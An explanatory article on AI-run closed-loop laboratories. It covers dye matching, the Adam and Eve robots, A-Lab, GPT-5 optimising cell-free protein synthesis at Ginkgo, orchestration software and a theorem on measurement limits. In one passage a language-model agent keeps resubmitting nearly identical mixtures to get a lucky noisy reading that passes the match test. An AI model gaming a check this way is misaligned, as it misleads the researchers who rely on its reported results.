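# Measurement and Sensing as the Bottleneck in AI-Run Laboratories

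## What is a closed-loop laboratory?

In a closed-loop laboratory, the results of one experiment determine the next without a person deciding each step. Software chooses an experiment, machines prepare the sample, an instrument measures it, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. Chemists and materials scientists usually call this a self-driving laboratory. Research groups have built them to look for catalysts, drugs and new materials, and to work out what individual yeast genes do. The software works only from the instruments' output, so its choices can only be as good as what those instruments detect and what gets recorded.

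### One turn of the loop

Most accounts split the cycle into four steps: design, make, test and analyse. Biologists tend to call them design, build, test and learn. Matching a colour by mixing dyes is about the simplest task that needs all four. Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* that several groups use it for teaching and for cheap trials of new decision methods.

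In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (November 2026), Qin, Wu and colleagues gave a pipetting robot four liquids: red, yellow and blue food colouring in water, and plain water. The task was to reproduce the light absorption of a target mixture over repeated turns.

- Design: the software proposes four volumes that add up to 250 microlitres.
- Make: the robot dispenses them into one well of a 96-well plastic plate and mixes them by drawing the liquid up and releasing it.
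- Test: a plate reader shines light through the well and returns three numbers, the absorbance at wavelengths of 400, 600 and 700 nanometres.
- Analyse: the software compares those numbers with the target's, adds them to the table of earlier results, and revises its estimate of how volumes relate to absorbance.

For each recipe, the test step returns three numbers, which measure how much light the well absorbs at three wavelengths. It records nothing else about the well, including the colour a person would see. For one target, two different decision methods each found a mixture that matched within the plate reader's accuracy, but the mixtures were visibly different colours because they absorbed different amounts of light at other wavelengths. In *NIMO Controller*, Yoshikawa and Tamura (2026) ran the same kind of task with a camera and a formula for perceived colour difference. That test would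 have scored the two mixtures differently, so whether a mixture counts as a match depends on the instrument.

Each cycle of the Livermore loop took about 4.5 minutes of physical work and 16 to 19 seconds of decision-making. The physical work included pipetting and plate handling as well as measurement, so measurement was not necessarily the slow part.

### Automation, autonomy and what does the deciding

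A robot that fills 96 wells from a spreadsheet overnight is automated but not autonomous, because what happens in the first well doesn't change what it does in the last. Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms*, define automation as making a process occur without human intervention, and autonomy as a design in which feedback and adaptive decisions give the system some control over how it acts. An autonomous platform may still leave some tasks to people, but a process with every detail fixed in advance has no room for autonomy. Autonomy also reduces transparency, because the finished workflow may differ a good deal from the one the designer proposed, and nobody can reconstruct what happened without precise logs.

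Ross King, who built some of the earliest such machines, grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he calls level 3 closed-loop autonomy. At this level, the system chooses and runs experiments and updates a model, but people fix the question and the permitted actions in advance. The dye loop and most self-driving laboratories fit that description.

Two kinds of software can choose the next experiment. The traditional kind is a statistical optimiser, usually running Bayesian optimisation. In the dye loop, the optimiser began with 12 random mixtures and fitted a Gaussian process to the readings at each wavelength. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the absorbance of any untested mixture and gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which grows with distance from the mixtures already tested. A formula called the acquisition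 function combines the prediction and uncertainty into a single score for each candidate, roughly the expected improvement on the best result so far. The robot then prepares the highest-scoring mixture. People choose the variables, the goal and the form of the model beforehand.

The alternative is an agent built on a language model. Qin and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same numbers as text, in one long conversation, with a tool for running Python code. The prompt called the quantities x and y so that knowledge about colours would not help. The agent tried an equal mixture and then each pure liquid, before fitting one kind of curve after another to the readings. It never used Bayesian optimisation, though the software for it was installed.

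The agent matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 wells. The optimiser needed 21 and 34 wells for the first two and did not match the third within its 48. Each method had only one run per target, so these results are weak evidence for ranking them. The optimiser also started with 12 random wells, and the agent matched two of the targets in fewer than 12, so part of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the optimiser.

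Other evidence is less favourable to agents. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalysis search over 25 variables in which a language model kept to a narrow set of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. It also cites an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who randomly shuffled the measured results and found that an agent performed about as well as before, so its choices must have come from its training rather than from the laboratory's results. In the hybrid system that Möller, Bai and colleagues built, the agent writes a program that runs the optimiser, and takes over again when a result needs interpreting or the plan needs changing.

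### What the instruments detect

A plate reader measures light from many small wells in quick succession. In absorbance mode, it compares the light entering a well with the light coming out and reports the result as an optical density. An optical density of 1 means a tenth of the light gets through, and 2 means a hundredth. In fluorescence mode, it lights the well at one wavelength and measures the glow at another. Both modes are fast and cheap, but they produce only a few numbers per well, which can't by themselves identify the substance that absorbed the light or glowed.

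Liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LC-MS) is much better at telling substances apart. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a packed column, where different molecules travel at different speeds and come out at different times. The mass spectrometer then electrically charges the molecules and sorts them by their mass-to-charge ratio. The output is a series of peaks, each with a time, a mass-to-charge ratio and an area. Two molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement have the same mass, and the column does not always separate them. The area of a peak also does not translate directly into an amount, because some molecules take up charge more readily than others. Canty and colleagues use both LC-MS and a plate reader on a platform that makes dye-like molecules, with chromatography and mass spectrometry used to isolate and characterise the products.

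X-ray diffraction identifies crystalline solids. Their regular layers of atoms scatter X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing between the layers. A crystalline powder therefore produces a pattern of peaks, which software can compare with the patterns of known crystals. Material without a regular structure gives no sharp peaks, so it is easy to miss. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders that links a dispenser and a furnace to a diffractometer.

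Microscopes record images using ordinary light or the glow of fluorescent labels. An image keeps information that a plate reader averages away, such as whether ten cells are all slightly sick or one of them is dead. Another program must then turn the image into something an optimiser can use, such as a cell count.

### How a reading goes wrong

Suppose the dye robot fills three wells with the same recipe and the reader returns 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The random spread in these readings is noise. Repeats of the same experiment or measurement are called replicates, and a laboratory uses them to measure its noise. Bias is an error that is always in the same direction, as when a pipette delivers slightly too little blue every time. Averaging more wells reduces noise but not bias. Drift is an error that changes gradually. For example, if water evaporates from the dye reservoir, the same recipe gives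 a darker reading in the fourth hour than in the first, and the software may wrongly attribute the change to the recipe.

Calibration is the usual way to correct an instrument's bias. IAS's *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), a glossary for accredited laboratories, defines the first step as establishing how the instrument's readings relate to the values of measurement standards, which are references with known values and stated uncertainties. Some error remains after calibration. The maker of the dye loop's plate reader allows for an error of 1 percent plus 0.010 at the two longer wavelengths, so a reading of 1.00 could be off by 0.02. Qin and colleagues used those limits to decide when a mixture had matched its target.

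After the agent concluded that only noise separated its mixture from the target, it kept submitting nearly identical mixtures, which gave it more chances of a lucky reading. The best of many noisy readings of one recipe will overstate how good the recipe is.

A control sample has a known or expected result and shows whether the test is working. A well of plain water should read close to zero, so a reading of 0.2 suggests a fault in the plate or the reader. Measuring the same known mixture every hour would reveal drift. Biologists also use negative controls, which are treatments that should have no effect on the outcome. If a negative control has the same effect as the real treatment, the proposed explanation for the result is probably wrong.

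A measurement can be accurate and still be of the wrong quantity, which is a risk when a laboratory measures a proxy. In *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) used optical density as a proxy for yeast growth, since a well turns cloudier as cells multiply. The measurement is quick and does not disturb the cells. However, dead cells also make a well cloudy, and the reading does not show why a strain grew slowly.

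### From Adam to the 2026 Eve

Adam, a robot that King's group commissioned at the end of 2005, did that yeast work. It looked for the genes that encode certain enzymes, which biologists knew yeast had but had been unable to match to genes. Its software proposed candidates by comparing yeast's genes with genes for the same enzymes in other organisms. It then used a logical model of yeast metabolism to predict which nutrients would affect a strain that lacked the candidate gene. The robot grew that strain and normal yeast, with and without the nutrient, and compared the growth curves. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of those hypotheses. The researchers checked three of the 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

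One of Adam's conclusions was wrong, or at least poorly supported. The gene YIL033C encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, but Adam concluded that it encodes the enzyme glutaminase. Although the growth data fitted that hypothesis, the gene's regulatory role could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, and growth curves alone could not distinguish the two explanations.

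*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes drug screening by Eve, King's second robot. The team engineered some yeast strains to depend on a parasite's enzyme and others to depend on the human version. A promising compound slowed the strains with the parasite enzyme but not those with the human one. Eve could test more than 10,000 compounds a day, and in its learning mode it picked batches of 64 that combined high predicted activity with high uncertainty. Its best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound previously investigated against cancer, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*. Eve's search for new uses of known drugs ran in its plain screening modes, which test a whole library and then retest the hits, so this result depended more on automation than on Eve choosing its own experiments.

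In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) brought the closed loop into an ordinary chemistry laboratory. A free-roaming robot searched for better catalysts for producing hydrogen from water with light. It carried vials between stations for weighing, dispensing, capping and irradiation, then to a gas chromatograph that measured the hydrogen (ChemistryViews). A Bayesian search over ten variables directed 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the starting ones.

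Language-model agents appeared in 2023 with Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment documentation, write code and run chemical experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks later connected GPT-5 to a remotely operated laboratory for six rounds of experiments on making proteins outside cells.

In September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced an updated Eve that combines language models with the older logical methods. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) started from a database of about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. One program looked for patterns among mutant strains, such as poor resistance to lithium, and another linked those patterns to the levels of amino acids inside the cells. Together they produced 1,933 hypotheses of the kind "less arginine, more resistance to caffeine". Agents running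 on GPT-4o drafted experiments, picked the best draft and turned it into a file the robots could run. The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with the stressful chemical, the amino acid, both or neither, while a plate reader tracked growth. A mass spectrometer then measured what had accumulated in the cells.

The second measurement mattered because each hypothesis had two parts: the added nutrient should build up inside the cell, and the build-up should change the cell's resistance. Resistance changed in the predicted direction for three of nine hypotheses, but both parts held for only one, in which extra arginine made caffeine more toxic. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but it did not measurably build up inside the cells. With growth curves alone, that hypothesis would have seemed fully confirmed.

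Negative controls ruled out other interpretations of the data. Glutamine worsened the effect of acetic acid, but leucine, the control, worsened it about as much. Of the 976 mass spectrometer injections, 336 were quality-control samples used to correct for differences between batches.

Only one of the nine hypotheses came from Eve's own earlier results, which is the step that closes the loop. A model fitted to data from yeast exposed to formic acid ranked the substances associated with better growth, and the system chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had. It partly protected the cells, increasing growth by about 7 percent for each millimole per litre. Another hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, needed no new experiment because the database already held data from proline's use as a control.

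The workflow is not fully automated, according to the paper, although the university headlined its announcement *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some of the plates, and carried scripts and data between machines that had no network connection. They also reviewed every proposed experiment for safety before the robots ran it.

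## How is a working loop built, step by step?

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which builds and runs robotic laboratories, published the results of connecting the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston. For six months GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein, robots mixed them and measured the results, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design more. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, give enough detail to follow one recipe from the model's proposal to the measurement. They are all current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

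### The task

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins outside living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the liquid, called lysate, which contains the machinery that reads DNA and assembles proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, plus amino acids, salts, an energy source and other ingredients. The ingredients interact, so the best amount of one depends on the amounts of the others.

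The goal was to minimise the cost of ingredients per gram of protein. A recipe can do that by costing less per litre or by yielding more protein per litre. The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein, an engineered jellyfish protein that glows green. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the team picked it because the glow is a fast and unambiguous signal. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, that people chose the problem, the goal and the limits on what GPT-5 could vary.

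### From a design to robot instructions

GPT-5 produced a data file rather than instructions for the robots. The file listed the volume of every reagent in every reaction on one plastic plate with 384 wells. It was in JSON, a text format that arranges data in labelled fields. Ginkgo's programmers used Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, to write a schema, which is a set of rules about the fields a file must contain and the values they may take. Any file that broke these rules was rejected.

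The schema checked each design at three levels. For the whole plate, it checked the layout, the reserved columns, and the number and position of the controls. For each reaction, it checked the number of replicates. For each reagent list, it checked that the laboratory had the reagents in stock and that the volumes were within the permitted range. Some designs failed these checks, so the researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

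The rules mostly concern whether the robots can carry out a design, so a pointless experiment could still pass, although Smith and colleagues describe this as a filter for scientific validity. Of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed, the researchers found two with fundamental flaws after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, and the reactions exceeded the permitted 20 microlitres. The programmers added a rule against that. In the other, GPT-5's own code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so the wells ended up with only glucose and ribose and made no protein. Scientific American may be describing the first plate when it reports that GPT-5 tried to fit in so many new reagents that it set the volume of water below zero, and that Ginkgo's technicians ran the experiment anyway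 at a slightly larger volume.

The designs that passed then went through a selection step. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, criticised and scored them. The researchers used no scores in the next two rounds, and in the final round they graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts. The second model's scores had no obvious value, since the best recipes came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike.

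Custom software turned each selected file into a run on Catalyst, the program that controls Ginkgo's equipment. Ginkgo's staff had written all the Catalyst protocols beforehand, so GPT-5 could change what went into a well but not the order of the steps or the plate reader's settings. Each instrument sits on its own cart, with a robotic arm that lifts plates on and off a track running between the carts.

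### Filling and reading one plate

Each 20-microlitre reaction contained 2 microlitres of a base mixture of buffer, salts and amino acids, 2 microlitres of DNA solution and 5 microlitres of lysate. The remaining 11 microlitres were for the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary. An acoustic dispenser added these ingredients, using sound to move tiny droplets from one plate to another.

A plate held 78 recipes with four replicates of each, which filled 312 wells. The first three columns held standards, which were purified green protein at 15 known concentrations, with three wells for each. The plate also had positive controls, which should produce protein, and negative controls, which should not.

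Before incubation, a plate reader took a first measurement to confirm that the standards were in place and the lysate had gone in. The plates then usually spent 20 hours at 30 degrees Celsius under foil seals. Afterwards, a dispenser diluted each well with salt solution to make the readings more even. A second plate reader then shone blue light into the wells and measured the green glow, averaging 30 flashes per well.

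Brightness is measured in arbitrary units, so the analysis software used the standards to convert it to concentration. It fitted a curve to their brightness, discarding outliers, and applied the curve to every other well on that plate. If the reader's lamp dims, the standards dim along with the samples, and most of the error cancels out. But the curve can't correct for a dispenser that delivers too little lysate to one reaction.

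In the first round, GPT-5 noted that replicate wells with the same recipe differed too much, with a standard deviation above 40 percent of the mean. Ginkgo's staff tested the stock solutions by hand, diluted several that the acoustic dispenser had trouble moving accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical standard deviation then fell to 17 percent of the mean. Averaging four wells would halve that to about 8 or 9 percent, not counting errors that shift a whole plate at once.

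### What GPT-5 received, round by round

| Round | Plates | Different recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | No earlier results; GPT-5 relied on its training |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some of the extra reagents GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Web access, a computer, a key preprint, metadata, better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
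| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection of designs by rubric |

For the first three rounds, the file returned to GPT-5 contained protein concentrations. From the fourth round on, it also included raw brightness readings, control results, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors, a measure of how well the standard curve fitted, instrument settings and the actual incubation time.

Incubation time shows why such metadata matters. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Others went into a different incubator for six hours with shaking. A model given only concentrations could easily attribute a difference to the recipe when it came from the incubator.

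Performance jumped in the fourth round, but the experiment can't show how much of that was due to the metadata. In the same round, GPT-5 also gained access to the internet, data analysis tools and the preprint describing the record it was trying to beat, and the reactions used a new DNA design and better lysate. Testing these changes one at a time would have helped separate their effects, but it would have required more plates.

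Some of GPT-5's ideas predate the preprint. It had already proposed replacing expensive nucleotide triphosphates, building blocks for RNA, with cheaper monophosphates. This substitution was central to the earlier record. GPT-5 also suggested so many new reagents that the researchers had it rank them, then bought those they could find, several of which ended up in the best recipes.

### The result and the baseline

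The best recipe made the green protein for $422 per gram, against $698 for the previous record, a fall of 40 percent. It yielded 3.04 grams per litre against 2.39, a rise of 27 percent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the scale at more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith and colleagues give those figures for the project as a whole, and attribute 480 plates and 29,527 recipes to the six rounds. (The recipe counts for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008.)

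The previous record came from Olsen and colleagues in Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University, who had tested 1,231 recipes. Smith and colleagues compared their results with Stanford's published figures, not with a side-by-side run of the old recipe. They used the same ingredient prices, which makes the costs comparable. The protein yields are less comparable because each group prepared its own lysate, and lysate quality affects yield. Making the Stanford recipe with Ginkgo's lysate would show how much of the 27 percent is due to the recipe.

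The published prices imply that roughly half the saving per gram came from a cheaper litre of mixture and half from more protein in each litre. A litre of the Stanford mixture cost $1,676, while the new one cost about $1,283, at $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre. Reagents other than lysate and DNA made up only about $144 of the Stanford cost, so even if GPT-5 had found free replacements for all of them, most of the $393 saving per litre would still have to come from using less lysate and DNA. The new recipe cuts lysate from 30 to 25 percent of the volume and lowers the DNA concentration by about two-fifths. The robots' standard protocol put those amounts into every well, so this part of the saving seems to come more from how people set up the experiment than from GPT-5's choices, although its recipes did have to work with less of both.

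Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own, according to Buntz. He also said it is hard to know how much his group's publication helped GPT-5.

People also did much of the physical work. They prepared the lysate, the purified standards and the stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the carts. After the fourth round, the team grouped the leading recipes by composition and picked a varied set of cheap ones to retest. They did this partly on the robots, in plates with 96 larger wells, and partly by hand, in two-millilitre tubes. The record was measured in those tubes.

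### What one glowing protein leaves unknown

The retests matter because the same recipe's yield varied widely between containers. The record recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes, 0.66 in 96-well plates and 0.29 in the 384-well plates that GPT-5's loop used. A likely reason is that oxygen reaches the liquid more easily in a tube, where more of the liquid's surface is exposed.

The ranking of recipes also changed between plates and tubes. Of the six top recipes Smith and colleagues list, the record recipe, which was the cheapest per gram in tubes, had the lowest yield in 384-well plates, so software that ranked the six by plate yield alone would have put it last. The recipe with the highest plate yield, 0.78 grams per litre, came fifth on cost in tubes, and its replicates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Plate yield was a useful proxy for narrowing thousands of recipes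 down to a few, but not for identifying the cheapest of those few.

Green fluorescence also measures only this protein, and only the copies that have folded into their glowing shape. To see whether a recipe worked for other proteins, the researchers used one of the six to make 12 of them. Six were plentiful enough to show up as bands on a gel, which separates proteins by size. A more sensitive test, which produces light when a short tag on the end of the protein binds its partner, detected nine, and the other three were not detectable by either test. Neither test shows whether a protein has folded properly or works, which a drug maker would need to know.

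Ginkgo has since planned a contest between human scientists and OpenAI's agents that addresses some of this. As Zhang (张) reported in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！* (2026), the first round again uses the green protein, and the next two use harder proteins, with correct folding among the criteria. Everyone's recipes go to the same robots, which removes a difference that bothered Jewett about the February result. His students had mixed their 1,231 recipes by hand.

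### The layers of any loop

Apart from the biology, the Ginkgo system has much the same parts as other closed loops. *ChemOS*, a 2020 paper on software for chemistry laboratories, describes the essential planning, making and measuring, plus a database, analysis of results and a way for researchers to interact with the system. A central workflow manager connects them all. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the similar software that runs A-Lab, the robotic powder laboratory in Berkeley.

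| Layer | Its job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Move, treat and measure samples | Ginkgo's dispensers, incubators and plate readers |
| Drivers | Turn a general command, such as "open the door", into the message a particular device accepts | A-Lab's Python code for its furnaces |
| Orchestration software | Schedules steps, reserves equipment and moves samples between devices | Catalyst, AlabOS |
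| Database | Stores each sample's history, readings and metadata | A-Lab's store of samples, devices, tasks and experiments |
| Analysis | Turns raw readings into results | Converting brightness into protein concentration |
| Decision-maker | Chooses the next experiment | GPT-5, a statistical optimiser or a person |

Each layer hides detail from the one above it, which keeps the system manageable. GPT-5 could plan reactions without details of how a robotic arm grips a plate. In A-Lab, people and programs submit experiments in the same standard format, so the laboratory can replace its decision-maker without rewriting the drivers. *ARES OS 2.0* (Sloan, Waelder and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that takes the same modular approach and is meant for materials science, chemistry and biology.

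The drawback is that the decision-maker learns about a fault only if every layer in between reports it. During the first three rounds at Ginkgo, a liquid-handling error could change a concentration without being reported to GPT-5.

### Keeping track of samples

Orchestration software has to know where every sample is. A reading is useless, or worse, if the software attaches it to the wrong recipe.

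AlabOS tracks samples by position. Each position holds one sample at a time, such as a slot in a furnace, and A-Lab has 289 of them on or around its devices. Whenever a robot or a person moves a sample, its database entry must change to match. A sample keeps its identity when its powder goes into a new container, and the database keeps the list of its past positions after the sample leaves the laboratory.

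A task must reserve a device or position before using it. To heat a batch, a task reserves a furnace with eight positions, then a robotic arm to load them. It releases the arm while the furnace runs so that other tasks can use it, then reserves it again to unload. The software blocks commands from any task that does not hold the reservation, which prevents two tasks from sending the arm to different places or putting two samples in one slot.

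*UniLabOS* (2025) describes a system that keeps separate maps of where samples are and how they can move. One map records what contains what, such as a well in a plate on a bench. Another records the possible physical routes, such as tubing between two vessels or the reach of a robotic arm. A move has to follow one of these routes, and the software can simulate it first to check for collisions. The database shows the sample in its new place only after the device confirms the move and a camera or other sensor, where one is available, checks it. The database also records what each sample was made from. In a battery laboratory, UniLabOS linked each test cell to its electrolyte, and the electrolyte to its batches of salt and solvent, so that researchers could trace an odd battery reading to a bad batch.

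ChemOS 2.0 connects its components through a shared instrument standard called SiLA2. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) notes that multi-step procedures need Python code to call and coordinate the devices. This gives programmers a lot of freedom, but it probably also leaves more of the failure handling to them.

### When a step fails

In AlabOS, a task can recover from an error its programmers foresaw, such as a gripper missing a vial, by retrying or by prompting a person to fix the problem. An unforeseen error ends the task. The software then cancels the steps that depended on that task and alerts the staff, who remove or replace the affected samples and reset the equipment.

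Fei and colleagues counted these errors over about a year and a half, while A-Lab processed more than 3,500 samples. Grinding and collecting the powder went wrong in 4.2 percent of 2,818 tasks, and X-ray diffraction in 4.7 percent of 2,658. About three-quarters of those errors were recoverable, because programmers had written 15 error-handling routines for the first task and 11 for the second. Heating in the box furnaces went wrong at a similar rate, 5 percent, but it had only two such routines, and just 15 percent of its errors were recoverable. Worn-out hardware and new communication faults caused some of the rest.

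These rates add up over a whole procedure. If errors in different steps are independent, a sample that goes through weighing, a box furnace, grinding and diffraction has about a 7 percent chance of at least one unrecoverable error. That is tolerable if a failed sample is simply missing from the results. But A-Lab's counts can't include faults that raised no error, where the task finished and a wrong reading went into the database.

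UniLabOS is stricter about when a move counts as complete. If the confirmation fails, the software restores the earlier database entry and reports an error. But if a pump stops halfway through a transfer, both the old entry and the intended one are wrong, and someone has to find out how much liquid moved. *UniLabOS* describes automatic recovery from physical faults as future work.

The developers did test a different kind of failure, in the battery laboratory, by disconnecting the computer at the station that assembles the cells. When the computer's regular signal stopped, the scheduler paused the tasks waiting for that station, while the station that mixes electrolytes kept working. After reconnection, the scheduler and the computer reconciled their records. This was a single demonstration, with no failure rates like those from A-Lab, so it gives little indication of how often the system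 would cope in daily use.

Both systems depend on evidence that each step happened. A device can acknowledge a command and then jam, so *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes testing any automated laboratory by following one sample through every operation and noting whether the evidence for each step is only an acknowledgement, a physical check or inconclusive. On Ginkgo's plates, the fluorescence reading before incubation was a physical check that the lysate had been added, but it was not designed to confirm the separate droplets of salt, sugar and nucleotide that made one recipe different from the next.

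## Why can better AI not replace a missing measurement?

Software cannot tell two situations apart if they produce the same record and it has no other information. During the first three rounds at Ginkgo, GPT-5 could have received the same low protein concentration for a bad recipe and for a good recipe with an ingredient left out of all four replicates. A more capable model might have suspected a dispensing fault, but it could not have determined from the concentration alone which recipe was affected.

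*Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control* (Peng, 2026) presents a "no free autonomy" theorem, which states that computation alone cannot remove uncertainty about something the equipment never recorded.

### The risk-floor theorem

The theorem concerns a single decision. The target T is the number the software would choose with all the relevant information, such as the ideal amount of water to add to a mixture. The software chooses an action a based on the record Y. The penalty is the squared error (T − a)², so missing by 2 millilitres counts four times as much as missing by 1. The risk is the average penalty over all the situations that arise in the laboratory, written E[(T − a)²], where E stands for the average.

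Now let m be the average of T among all the situations that produce the same record. The theorem is:

E[(T − a)²] ≥ E[(T − m)²]

No action based on Y can have an expected squared error below the risk floor, which is the part of the target's variance that Y leaves unexplained.

The proof takes a few lines. Split the error into two parts, T − a = (T − m) + (m − a), then square and average:

E[(T − a)²] = E[(T − m)²] + E[(m − a)²] + 2E[(T − m)(m − a)]

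The last term is zero. Among situations with the same record, m − a is fixed because m and a depend only on the record, and T − m averages to zero because m is the average of T. The term before it is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. Dropping that term gives the floor in the theorem, and the risk reaches this floor when a = m.

Statisticians call m the projection of T onto the record, and they call the remaining equation the projection identity. It splits the risk into two parts. Better AI can reduce E[(m − a)²], which comes from imperfect reasoning, and ideal software would bring it to zero. E[(T − m)²] comes from the record and is the same for any software.

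The identity also gives the value of an added sensor. Suppose the sensor supplies an extra reading, and m′ is the best estimate from the old record and the new reading together. The old estimate m is still a possible action, since the software can ignore the sensor. Putting m in place of a, and m′ in place of m, gives:

E[(T − m)²] − E[(T − m′)²] = E[(m′ − m)²]

The sensor lowers the floor by the average squared change it makes to the best estimate. A crude sensor that often changes the estimate may therefore be much more useful for this target than a very accurate one that never does, because the accurate one leaves the floor unchanged.

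Peng acknowledges that none of this mathematics is new. The statistician David Blackwell was comparing experiments by their usefulness for decisions in the early 1950s. Peng's addition is to apply the identity to every record a laboratory could produce within its limits on cost, speed and disturbance to the sample. Peng calls the lowest risk across all those records the frontier.

### Dry powder and damp powder

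In Peng's simplest example, a hidden condition reverses the correct action. In a chemical version, a robot might mix powder with water to make a paste and then test its strength. The paste is weak if it has too little or too much water. Half the batches of powder are dry and half are damp, and they look alike. After a certain strength reading, the next mix needs 10 millilitres more water if the powder is dry and 10 millilitres less if it is damp.

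With only the strength reading, the two possible corrections average to zero, so the best choice is to leave the recipe unchanged. The mix is then off by 10 millilitres every time, which gives a risk of 100. Guessing would be worse, because adding 10 millilitres would be exactly right half the time and off by 20 millilitres the other half, which gives a risk of 200.

If the robot has a moisture sensor that is right 80 percent of the time, and the sensor indicates dry powder, the best estimate is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 millilitres more water. The mix is then off by 4 millilitres if the sensor is right and by 16 if it is wrong, which gives a risk of 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 256 = 64.

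If a sensor is right with probability p, the best correction is 10(2p − 1) millilitres. The sensor lowers the risk by the square of that correction, leaving a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the original risk.

| Sensor is right | Best correction | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 ml | 100% |
| 65% | 3 ml | 91% |
| 80% | 6 ml | 64% |
| 95% | 9 ml | 19% |
| 100% | 10 ml | 0% |

A mediocre sensor therefore reduces the risk only slightly. These figures also assume that the software has an accurate estimate of the sensor's reliability. If the sensor is right 65 percent of the time but the software treats every reading as correct and always adjusts by 10 millilitres, it will be off by 20 millilitres in 35 percent of cases. The risk is then 140, which is higher than with no sensor. Treating every reading as correct is better than having no sensor only if the sensor is right more than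 75 percent of the time.

### Why repeats do not help

Testing the paste's strength a hundred times would not reduce the risk, because each result fits dry and damp powder equally well. Repeating a noisy measurement helps, but only by reducing the noise.

In Peng's second benchmark, the target depends on two unrelated quantities. Suppose the target is their sum, each has a variance of 1, and an instrument can measure either with a noise variance of 1. One reading of the first quantity halves its uncertainty and leaves a total risk of 1.5. A hundred readings of it leave 1.01. One reading of each quantity leaves 1.0, slightly better than a hundred readings of only one. At Ginkgo, extra replicates in 384-well plates would have made the estimate of plate yield more precise, but the record recipe won because of its yield in tubes.

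*Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the worst case instead of the average. One of its tests was to estimate how often an image classifier mislabels clothing in ordinary pictures and in pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Even with an assumed limit on how far the two error rates could differ, no number of human labels on the ordinary pictures alone brought the estimates to the target accuracy, but labelling some of both kinds did.

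They also use a formula to judge when a hidden effect is small enough to ignore. The worst-case average error rises by about 12 percent if the effect can shift the result by at most half the standard deviation of the noise, and by 46 percent if it can shift the result by a full standard deviation. More repeats shrink the noise but not the shift, so an effect that is negligible in a quick experiment can dominate the error in one with many repeats.

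In some settings, however, a laboratory can leave a small hidden effect unmeasured without raising the worst-case error. Zhu and colleagues show that this is possible when the noise is greatest under the same conditions where the hidden effect can vary only a little.

### The measurement-access audit

The theorem holds for every laboratory, so it can't show that a particular one lacks an important measurement. In a given laboratory, the floor may be too low to matter. Peng therefore proposes an audit that the laboratory would carry out before letting software act alone.

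The first step of the audit is to specify the target, the penalty for missing it, and when the software must act. Timing matters because a result can't improve a decision that has already been made. An overnight X-ray measurement therefore counts as available data for a loop that acts once a day, but not for one that acts every hour.

The laboratory then lists everything the software will have at that moment, including sensor readings, images, logs, calibration data and stored results. Peng notes that a person at the bench also uses observations that nobody has turned into data, such as the texture of a precipitate or the age of a reagent, and these observations can be lost when a robot takes over.

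The laboratory then estimates the risk with the present record and the risk with the best information anyone could obtain, perhaps from a slow or destructive test on some trial samples. The difference between the two risks is the oracle gap. If the gap is within the laboratory's tolerance, the present record is good enough.

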